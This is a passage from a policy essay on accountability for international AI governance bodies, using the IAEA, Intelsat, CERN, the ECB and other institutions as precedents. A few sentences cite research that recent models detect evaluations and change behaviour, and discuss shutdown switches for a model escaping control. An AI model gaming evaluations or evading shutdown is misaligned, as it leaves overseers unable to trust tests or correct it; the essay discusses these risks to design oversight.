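The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect secrets, with procedures for alleged breaches. It also lets a country arrange "managed access", for example by covering sensitive equipment before inspectors enter a room. Under rules the Board approved in 1997, a country can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency needs that country's consent to declassify it. Iran quotes most of these provisions in a letter the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

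There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A company that has spent years improving its uranium centrifuges does not want competitors to see the design, which could also help a government build a bomb. When a company asks the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, not to send information to the IAEA, the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the IAEA's needs. Details of where a plant stores its uranium could help thieves or an attacking air force. Governments that expected inspectors to publish everything they saw would probably admit them to fewer places.

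These reasons do not explain why the agency also keeps its old records closed. McIntosh and Burr found that the Board decided in 1996 to release most of its documents after two years, but never published the decision and released very few documents. The original proposal would have exempted from release the Safeguards Implementation Report, the document most useful for comparing how the agency treats different countries. Even Board minutes from the 1950s were closed in Vienna, although researchers could read some of them in American and British archives.

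### The dispute over the state-level concept

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear facilities that countries had declared. How often they visited depended largely on the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material. Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered that year, showed that a country could pass these inspections while building a bomb elsewhere. The agency then began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and later adapted its inspections to those assessments. It came to call this practice the state-level concept.

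Russia challenged the concept in 2012, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that Russian officials were complaining of discrimination and double standards. Other governments shared some of the concerns and asked whether agency officials would make political judgements about countries, what information they would use, and whether they could do this without the approval of the Board or the General Conference. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the agency also had to clarify whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere.

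The secretariat answered in 2013 with an 11-page report, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Member states asked for more, so it held six technical meetings and produced a second report of more than 60 pages, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The second report lists six factors that influence how the agency inspects a country:

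1. The type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the agency has already drawn about the country.
2. The country's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities.
3. The capabilities of the national or regional system that accounts for nuclear material.
4. The agency's ability to use particular safeguards measures there.
5. The nature and scope of the country's cooperation.
6. The agency's past experience of inspecting it.

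The agency also promised to use uniform procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement. It disclosed that it had tailored plans for 53 countries, and it had already concluded that nuclear material in all of them was in peaceful use. So far, then, it had mainly used the plans to decide where it could safely inspect less. But it did not release the plans, which are internal documents. Both reports were for official use only, but the public can read them because Arms Control Law posted them too.

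The reports did not satisfy Russia. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, welcomed the assurance that political considerations would play no part, but called the fifth and sixth factors subjective because they depend on the secretariat's opinion of a country. He wanted a complete list of what the secretariat could consider. He also warned that foreign intelligence services might use the agency to check their own information or put pressure on a rival. He argued that if the secretariat relied on information from anything other than its own inspections, it should disclose the source and defend the information before the Board.

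Rockwood thought some critics were using the dispute to weaken the agency's right to look for undeclared material at all. She found Russia's objections surprising because Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, accepts inspections only voluntarily. The critics' motives do not settle whether their objections are right. A country that keeps turning inspectors away gives them a reason to return, but an official could also use "poor cooperation" to justify singling out an unpopular government.

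Berdennikov's rule on sources would go too far. A government that learned of a secret plant from an informant might not tell the agency if the agency had to reveal the source. The agency could instead tell the suspected country the allegation, so that the country can respond, and let an independent reviewer examine the source.

### Iran's allegations of leaks in 2025

In its confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous and complained that the agency had offered no proof, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

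Iran soon made the opposite accusation. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that an unnamed Iranian intelligence source accused the agency of giving Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The source claimed that captured Israeli documents proved this.

The documents that Iranian outlets published on 12 June, the day the Board found Iran in breach, were much less damaging. Iran International describes emails and an alleged 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the agency asked Grossi for a meeting. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador and became head of the agency in 2019. In the documents, the Jerusalem Post found only public records, routine consultations and the Israeli ambassador's own emails. The Post is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral, but a request for a meeting is not evidence of a leak.

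After the war with Israel that June, Iran's parliament voted 221 to none, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the agency, Iran International reports. An adviser to the parliament's speaker announced that Grossi could no longer enter the country (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)).

Grossi called the accusations "lies" that November and said the bombed sites were already well known, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). This is a good answer about the sites, but it does not address the scientists' names. To answer that charge in detail, the agency might have to disclose what it knew about the scientists and who had seen the files. In November 2026, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*).

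Iran has much better evidence for its complaint that the agency's reports reach journalists early. For example, in June 2026 AFP (2026) described a confidential report it had seen on the agency's lack of access to Iran's nuclear material. A February 2015 report leaked weeks before its official release. In its 2021 letter, Iran noted that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could open such reports on GovAtom, the agency's restricted website. Any of them could be the source. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Iran's foreign ministry blames American and European pressure on the agency, but it gives no evidence of who leaked the reports.

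Leaks are a poor substitute for publication because the leaker can choose the journalist and the timing, and the accused country has to respond while most readers cannot check the text. Publishing a redacted version on the day the Board receives the report would remove much of the leaker's advantage.

Iran, by contrast, asked the agency to include less detail, send the reports only to Board members and publish nothing without its consent. The wording of paragraph 5 gives some support to its demand for consent, and some details do look unnecessary. Under its arrangements with Iran, the agency may publish broad quantities of nuclear material and a list of facilities, but the reports gave quantities in grams and described how facilities were built. Iran warned in 2005 that such information could help someone plan an armed attack. But a veto over publication would let a government under suspicion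 suppress the evidence against it.

### The chemical-weapons agency's confidentiality commission

Iran's 2021 letter also made a more useful proposal, a commission to settle confidentiality disputes. It would follow the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical factories that have trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, include procedures for handling alleged breaches.

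If a government alleges a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate, and can discipline staff or, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. A dispute between a government and the organisation goes to a commission of 20 people, four from each of five regional groups. The same rules that protect secrets entitle every member government to other countries' declarations and general reports on inspections, so governments as well as the secretariat can know who is complying.

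A similar commission could have compared the Israeli documents that Iran claimed to have with the IAEA's files. It could also have checked who had opened Iran's letters, then published its conclusion without releasing the letters. It could not have proved that no employee ever passed on a name in conversation, and Iran might have rejected the result. But Iran would have found it harder to dismiss a body it had proposed. The OPCW offers little evidence of how well such a commission works under pressure, because governments appear never to have brought a dispute to the one it has.

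### What an AI inspectorate could publish

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would review training code and would initially have continuous physical access to AI chips. An engineer who spent a week reading a rival's training code could remember a valuable technique without copying any files.

The authority could reduce this danger by collecting less information. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran can have inspectors examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending the designs to Vienna. The authority's inspectors could likewise read code at the data centre and take away only their findings and a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, but it cannot be used to reconstruct the file. The authority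 could publish the fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that cleared reviewers could later confirm that a company was using the same model inspectors had tested.

Whether the authority should publish something would depend on what a reader could do with it:

| Information | Publish at once | Publish later | Cleared reviewers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The digital fingerprint | Nothing, unless equally capable models are already public | Access for testing on the developer's premises, without a copy |
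| Training methods | That a new method has affected the limit | The approximate gain in efficiency, if this gives little away | The code and the recipe |
| Capability results | The overall result, who tested the model and under what conditions | Flaws that the developer has fixed, and retired test questions | Current test questions and dangerous answers |
| Inspection counts | Quarterly figures for each country, including refusals | Dates and places of surprise inspections | Tip-offs and plans for future inspections |
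| Threshold decisions | The new limit, the votes and the main reasons | Minutes and the full risk estimate | Evidence that would reveal a dangerous method |

The inspection counts would be the easiest to publish and would address much of the complaint about unequal treatment. Suppose country A has 400,000 AI chips and 40 inspections a year, while country B has 100,000 chips and 60 inspections. Per chip, B is inspected six times as often as A. The authority might have a good reason, such as an earlier violation, but it would have to give that reason. If the figures were published after each quarter, a cheat could not use them to find out where inspectors were going next.

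Capability results need more care. If the authority published its test questions, developers could train their models to answer them, and some correct answers might help a reader make a weapon. A favourable result could also be wrong because, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure works well when a company uses trade secrecy to hide a simple system, but not when the system games the evaluation. This is a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated himself. If he is right, publishing more test scores would not be enough, and outside reviewers would need to run different tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

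A new training limit must be made public immediately, because developers cannot obey a limit they do not know about. A ban on researching a particular method is harder to announce. A precise description might teach people the method, but a vague one would also stop harmless research. The authority could privately warn the few laboratories close to discovering it, much as the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. A scientist under a secrecy order could not complain in public, so every order should automatically go to cleared reviewers who could cancel it.

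The authority would also need a fixed date for publishing any document it had held back. Otherwise officials might keep it secret long after the danger had passed, as the ECB did with its letter to Ireland. The treaty could require the release of minutes and risk estimates after, say, one year, unless an independent panel found a passage still dangerous. The panel would withhold only that passage, and neither the authority nor the inspected country could extend the secrecy alone.

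## Bodies that operate a technology as well as regulate it

An inspectorate such as the IAEA does harm mainly by failing to notice what others are doing. Forethought's Intelsat plan would create a project that builds and runs AGI as well as regulating it. If one of the project's models shut down a hospital network, the project itself would have caused the damage. Its engineers would know most about what went wrong, and its board would have reasons to accept an account that cleared them. Countries whose hospitals relied on the model could not simply stop using it in protest. The project would also earn more as it sold more, so it would always have a financial interest in the decision whether to release a new model.

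International bodies that already run a technology for their members have answered the resulting questions in different ways:

| Body | Who votes | Who audits | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, satellite communications, under its permanent rules from 1973 | Each country had one vote in an assembly, but the board that ran the system weighted votes by use | Independent auditors chosen by the board | Members shared outside claims that insurance did not cover, and could not claim for failed services themselves |
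| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Each member state has one vote | A member state's national audit office | CERN, which is immune from most lawsuits but has to offer another way of settling claims |
| T2, the Eurosystem's network for large payments | The ECB's Governing Council | The central banks' own auditors, with outside consultants after failures in 2020 | The central banks pay affected banks a small fixed sum plus interest |
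| eu-LISA, the agency that runs EU border and police databases | Member states and the European Commission, on a management board | The European Court of Auditors for money, a separate supervisor for personal data | The agency or the member state at fault, and victims can sue |

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the US government wanted a global satellite network as a quick victory in the space race. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building one that served only rich countries. Congress therefore created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat under interim agreements (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*).

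The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European votes. For certain decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra votes required fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

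COMSAT managed the satellites and also cast the American votes on the committee that supervised its work, so other members who thought it had run the system badly had to persuade COMSAT itself.

The United States had gained this early control by promising to negotiate permanent agreements later, which it expected to be less favourable and which took effect in February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40%. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. With 40%, the United States could always prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to block the second route. COMSAT's management contract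 ran until 1979. Until an international Director General took over, a Secretary General could observe but not join COMSAT's major contract negotiations, and had no authority to supervise the company.

Forethought's plan, like Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, starts with an American majority and leaves permanent terms for later. Intelsat's members all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise of better terms believable. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows.

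Intelsat was much more accountable to its members than to anyone else. Under its operating agreement, which the Government of Malta has put online, any member could inspect the accounts. Members could also take Intelsat to arbitration, and the tribunal could annul Intelsat's decisions. But the hearings were private, and people who only used the satellites to make telephone calls could not bring a case.

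Members also had to consult Intelsat before they set up a separate international satellite system. Its assembly had six months to advise on matters including whether the new system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". Intelsat was judging its own competitors, though it could only make recommendations, and satellites for national security were exempt. Regional systems became serious rivals in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices, and the rich countries lost interest in keeping it public. Its members privatised it in 2001. A small treaty organisation remained to check that the new company kept serving countries that depended on it.

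An AGI project with the powers Forethought describes could refuse a rival permission to train a large model, so it would not face the competition that eventually disciplined Intelsat. Its members would need another way to put pressure on it if it performed badly.

### CERN

CERN, founded in 1954, gives each of its member states one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Governments probably tolerate this because little is at stake when they lose a vote. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so a country that wanted a different particle detector can still read the results from the one CERN chose.

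An AGI project could not publish everything. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a "CERN for AGI" could prevent espionage if it employed people from around the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection.

CERN has also had to judge whether its own work was safe. Before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the machine would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the danger. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying planets or stars, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed their conclusion. American courts dismissed a lawsuit over the danger, and in 2010 the German Constitutional Court turned down a complaint because the woman who brought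 it had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen.

The choice of authors looked bad, but the argument was sound, and any physicist could check it against public evidence. The safety case for an AGI project would rest largely on tests of a secret model, and there is no natural record of similar systems running harmlessly for billions of years.

Nine days after the first beam in CERN's collider, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a large helium leak that shut the machine down for more than a year. CERN's experts had been right about the risk from black holes but had missed the faulty connection. The accident damaged only CERN's own equipment, so there were no outsiders to compensate.

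### The Eurosystem's payment outages

Banks in the euro area settle large payments through a system that the Eurosystem owns and runs. In 2020 the system, then called TARGET2, handled about €1.8 trillion a day. On 23 October that year it failed for around ten hours because of a software defect in a network device, and the backups did not restore it quickly. The ECB hired the consultancy Deloitte to review this and other failures from 2020. Deloitte's report, which the ECB published in July 2021, found weaknesses in how the central banks tested their backups, managed changes to the system and communicated with users. The ECB accepted its recommendations. This was a proper outside review, but the ECB had decided to hold it and chosen the reviewer.

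The successor system, T2, broke down for much of 27 February 2025. Engineers took hours to identify the cause, a hardware fault, and some people received their wages or pensions late. The Eurosystem investigated its own failure. Members of the European Parliament asked whether the ECB could be trusted to run a digital euro, an electronic currency it hoped to issue. The ECB therefore had a reason to avoid a harsh account of the outage, whether or not this influenced its officials.

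The ECB also oversees important payment systems, including T2, which the Eurosystem runs, and EURO1, which is private. It separates its overseers from the staff who run T2, but both groups ultimately answer to the Governing Council. The ECB can fine a private operator for breaking the rules, but a fine for T2's operators would only move money around within the Eurosystem.

Compensation is modest. A bank can claim €50 for the first payment that a malfunction delays to a later day, €25 for each of the next four and €12.50 for each one after that. Ten late payments to the same recipient would entitle it to €212.50, plus interest. The scheme does not cover a pensioner who could not pay the rent on time because the money came a day late.

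### eu-LISA and its outside supervisor

eu-LISA, based in Tallinn, runs databases that police and border guards use to check fingerprints, visas and alerts about wanted people. National authorities enter most of the data. The agency has grown steadily as EU lawmakers have given it new systems to build, such as the one that has recorded the entry and exit of non-EU travellers since October 2025.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, whom the European Parliament and the Council appoint, checks how eu-LISA handles personal data. The Supervisor can inspect the agency's systems, order changes, ban a use of data and impose fines of up to €500,000 a year. The law requires an audit of the main police database at least every four years, even if the agency reports no problems.

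In July 2025 journalists at Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports revealed that one of these audits had found thousands of security problems in that database, some of which a contractor had taken years to fix. Independent inspection had worked in that someone without a stake in the system had found the flaws. But the audit was confidential, and the public learned of it only from a leak. There was good reason to keep unrepaired weaknesses secret, but much less reason to hide how long repairs were taking.

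### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an international AGI project is the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed but never created. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, published the proposal in March 1946, in a report by advisers led by David Lilienthal. The authority would have controlled the world's uranium and owned or managed every dangerous nuclear plant. Countries could have carried out safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

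The advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections alone would be enough. A country producing fuel for power stations would take most of the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. Good scientists would not want careers as police officers, and those who took the job would fall behind the people they inspected. If the authority ran all the dangerous plants itself, its staff would know the field, and any such plant in other hands would be a clear violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants too. Forethought's plan to keep half the project's computing power outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

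Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added requirements that violators be punished swiftly and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake. If a great power seized the plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and to keep its veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreigners early. American allies dominated the UN at the time, so Moscow could expect to lose votes on penalties and on how the authority ran a large part of Soviet industry. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten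 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any plan that involved inspection, so the veto clause probably does not explain the failure by itself. But the order of concessions mattered. A country that is behind has little reason to stop while the leader keeps what it has. China could make the same objection to an American-led AGI project that invited it to join later as a minority investor.

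### Immunity from national courts

Member states usually give an international organisation immunity, so national courts cannot hear cases against it unless it agrees. Without immunity, the host country could use its courts to control the organisation, and judges in 100 countries could give it contradictory orders. Immunity becomes much harder to defend when the organisation injures people who have no other way to seek redress.

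In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a river. The epidemic killed almost 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. A UN-appointed panel of experts traced the source to the camp's surroundings but blamed the disaster on a combination of circumstances.

The convention that gives the UN immunity also requires it to provide some way of settling private claims. Lawyers for 5,000 cholera victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. The UN rejected the claims in 2013, arguing that they would require a review of political and policy matters. An American court then dismissed a lawsuit because of the UN's immunity, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. The plan relied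 on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

Victims of another organisation seemed to do better in court in 2019. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in India, and local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC over it (ELR, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, 2021). The US Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to one. It held that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). Foreign governments can be sued over commercial activity in the United States.

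The fishermen and farmers still lost. A district court held that the core of their complaint was the failure to ensure that the power station was built and run safely, and that this had happened in India. *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court*, published on EJIL: Talk!, explains that the approval of the loan in Washington did not count as the core. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2021. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) points out that the limited immunity is also only a default, because an organisation's charter can grant it more.

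Suppose an AGI project runs a model in Texas that cuts off the electricity in Nairobi. The victims could argue that the harmful act took place in Texas, which is a better argument than the Indian fishermen had. If the model ran in the project's Dutch data centre, they would probably have no case in the United States. If the project's founders gave it full immunity in the treaty, as founders of international organisations often do, neither location would help the victims.

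### Holding an international AGI project to account

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on audits, immunity, compensation or the investigation of accidents. It would let the project decide whether rivals could train a large model, and let the project's own board decide whether the project's models were ready for release.

The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened safety regulation. The founders of an AGI project could likewise leave inspection to a separate body, such as Belfield's agency, which would apply the same tests to the project and to everyone else. Votes on the agency's governing board should not depend on investment in the project, because the owners would then be inspecting themselves.

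Lilienthal's advisers would object that inspectors who never build anything cannot keep up with those who do. This is a serious problem in AI, where methods change within months. The inspectorate would need its own computing power, early access to the project's models and salaries high enough to attract people from leading laboratories. It could borrow engineers from the project as long as they did not review their own work. It would also need direct access to the company the project hired to develop AGI. Otherwise its staff could end up like Intelsat's first Secretary General, who watched the contractor without any power over it.

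A separate body should investigate accidents, because an inspector who approved a faulty model also has something to hide. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of both the airlines and the regulator that certified the aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. An equivalent for AGI should investigate automatically whenever a model causes a death or gets out of the project's control. The project would have to preserve its records and could not choose the reviewers itself, as the ECB did in 2020.

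Compensation is easier to arrange before anyone knows who the victims will be. The project could pay part of its revenue into a fund, and an independent tribunal could hear claims from anyone, including people in countries outside the project. If the fund ran short, members could cover the rest in proportion to their equity, as under Intelsat's rule. In a hypothetical case where a failure causes $80 billion of damage and the fund holds $50 billion, the United States would owe $15.6 billion of the remaining $30 billion. But Forethought reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, so those countries would together owe $3 billion, even if the victims were their own citizens. The treaty should charge only the countries that invested for any shortfall.

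International law has a stricter rule for satellites. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention does not pay within six months, victims' governments can demand the money from its members. A similar rule would give the founders of an AGI project a financial reason to supervise it closely, but it would not help after a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to claim.

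### Shutdown switches and divided models

To prevent such a catastrophe, Forethought relies more on physical controls than on legal ones. The founders would have shutdown switches, and the model would be encrypted so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock it.

The plan does not specify whether one country could shut everything down alone. If it could, any founder might do so by mistake or use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail. If each country had a 2% chance per year of causing a wrongful shutdown (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 17%. Requiring six countries to agree would make wrongful shutdowns much rarer, but they might not agree in time to stop a model that was escaping. Perhaps any two founders could be allowed to stop the data centres for three days, with six needed to keep them off for longer.

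Bostrom describes a more robust switch. Each country would regularly send a coded signal, and the data centres would keep running only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six could stop the data centres by withholding theirs. A data centre would also stop if a government seized it and cut its outside connections, unless the government's engineers managed to alter the hardware.

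Encryption protects the model less well once it is in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controls the machines might be able to copy it then. Unless secure hardware can prevent copying, the other founders may have little control after the vote to unlock the model.

These controls would mainly protect the founding governments from one another. The same governments would own most of the project and lose money every day it was shut down. A non-founding country that depended on the model would have no switch, and might be worse off if a founder used one. The treaty could require the project to keep an older, well-tested model running for hospitals and other essential services during a shutdown.

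### Bostrom's shareholder alternative

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary companies, rather than an international body, would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The government of the country where a company was based, most likely the United States, would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product, so an important new system would need the approval of both the company and a government. The company would have no special immunity, so people it harmed could sue it in ordinary courts.

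Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly less unequal. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares for them.

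Votes could be even more concentrated than shares. To illustrate how a company might separate profits from control, Bostrom imagines some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000. If founders and other key parties held 1% of the shares, and only theirs had 1,000 votes each, they would have 91% of the votes. He would prefer votes to be widely distributed, but thinks founders may need special rights to protect a company's mission.

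The operator and the regulator are also less separate than they look. The American government would collect most of the tax on the company's profits, and in one version of the model it would help the company by holding back its competitors. Bostrom wants the government to promise, if possible in laws and treaties, that it would never nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Foreign investors would need that promise, but it would also bind later American voters, who might decide that a company with AGI had become too powerful to leave in private hands.

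Bostrom's model could start almost immediately, since American AI companies already have shareholders and some form of regulator. An international project would take years to negotiate and might never find enough support. Its founders could still borrow from Bostrom's model by making the project open to lawsuits, as a company is. A company under Bostrom's model could accept the accident investigators and the compensation fund without waiting for a treaty.

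## Where the comparison with central banks and nuclear inspectors fails

Most safeguards for an AGI authority, including audits, parliamentary hearings and accident investigations, come from bodies that do a different job. Some of the differences between AI and money or nuclear material strengthen the democratic objection to such an authority, and others weaken it.

### Results that outsiders can check

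The ECB aims for inflation of 2%, so its failure was obvious in October 2022, when prices in the euro area were 10.6% higher than a year earlier. IAEA inspectors also have figures to work with, as they try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

AI capability has no agreed unit. Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, but a benchmark stops being useful once many models score near the top (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Rost adds that a test can reveal a capability but cannot prove that a model lacks it. For example, a model with a 0.3% chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt would still have about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. At the same success rate, an attacker who used the model for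 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

Computation is much easier to measure, and inspectors might find it easier to track than nuclear technology. According to Belfield, each type of dual-use equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, far more than many steps of the AI supply chain. But computation is only an input. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more computation for each answer, which a limit on training computation does not cover. An inspector could correctly certify that a company had obeyed the limit while its system became more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

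Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that accountability depends on overseers being able to evaluate a body's work. Legislators and their staff economists can judge for themselves whether a central bank has met its target, assess its testimony, and influence who runs it next, so a weakness in one check need not undermine the others. If overseers could no longer evaluate the work, all the checks would weaken together.

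Rost writes about a superintelligent AI that holds governing powers, whereas people would run an AGI authority. But those people might depend heavily on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to verify the results. An authority that worked this way could find it hard to explain its conclusions to a parliament.

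The lack of a good measure therefore strengthens the democratic objection, especially to an authority that judges what models can do rather than counting chips. But a good measure would not be enough by itself. The ECB can be judged against measured inflation, yet no member of its Executive Board lost their job over the inflation of 2022.

### Scope

Interest rates affect almost everyone, but a central bank has only a few instruments. IAEA inspectors deal with a small number of materials, and governments still run their own power stations and choose their energy policies.

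An AGI project could influence many more decisions than a central bank or a nuclear inspectorate. If its models taught children, advised doctors and assessed benefit claims, its board would affect education, health and welfare policy every time it changed the values the models followed. Bengio and colleagues note in their safety report that a few models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread to all of these applications.

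The Intelsat plan would require two-thirds of the votes for a decision about the models' values. That would involve more governments in the decision, but not the ministers and parliamentary committees responsible for schools or hospitals. Central banks are usually defended on the grounds that voters keep control of everything else, and that defence would hardly apply here.

This objection is weaker against a regulator such as ISIA. ISIA would decide which models nobody was allowed to build, but countries would still decide how their schools used existing ones.

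### Speed

The IAEA began work in 1957, but its Board did not approve the Additional Protocol, which widened its inspection rights, until 1997. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts the decades it took to build the nuclear regime with the pressure to develop AI institutions faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also points to the slow pace of diplomacy, and warns that industry could capture the regulator.

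Central banks are a better precedent for acting quickly. The ECB, for example, gave Cyprus four days to agree on a rescue programme. Elected legislatures would struggle to set a limit that might need changing within days, because major laws usually take years while the best models improve from month to month. The need for speed is therefore a reason to let experts adjust the details, and it is a stronger objection to a treaty that is hard to amend than to delegation.

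Frequent changes would still make an authority harder to judge. The safety report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. If an authority changed its limit every month, voters would have to assess 48 decisions after four years, and researchers might be unable to tell which had helped.

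### Decisions that later voters cannot reverse

The ECB raised interest rates in April and July 2011, as the euro crisis was getting worse, and had reversed both increases by December. The reversal did not restore every job or business lost in the meantime, so even monetary mistakes can do permanent damage, but the ECB could at least stop making the mistake.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so if an authority approved a release, voters could not reverse it at a later election. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, and warn that users can remove the safeguards from models with public weights relatively easily.

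Approving releases one at a time would add to the danger, because a regulator might consider only how much each new model increases the risk from those already available. Suppose the authority accepted a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from each release. After 20 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, even though nobody had approved a risk that large.

The irreversibility of a release is a strong objection to letting a small board permit one. It is a weaker objection to letting the board delay a release, since a later board can end the delay. It is also a reason to have an authority, because without one a company may be able to make the same release with no public vote.

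### Governments that do not answer to voters

All 21 euro countries elect their governments, so voters choose, at least indirectly, everyone who appoints the ECB's leaders. Only about half of the world's countries are democracies. Governments that never face a free election could hold close to half the votes in ISIA's Conference of the Parties. China would hold one of the two votes in the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose. So giving governments more control over such a body would not necessarily give voters more control.

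Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore favors a coalition of democracies over a project that represents everyone. It questions whether a global democracy is feasible, and it cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

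Forethought's most debatable argument is that, for moral diversity, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. By that reasoning, a project run by one city's million residents would already gain six powers of ten, but almost everyone in the world would still have no say. The argument may show that avoiding a dictator matters most, but it does not justify excluding India, a democracy with more people than all nine founding countries together.

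A regulator has less freedom to choose its members than a project that builds AGI does. A limit on training has to bind China too, so a regulator may need authoritarian governments to join even though their votes make it less democratic.

### Companies and single governments as the alternative

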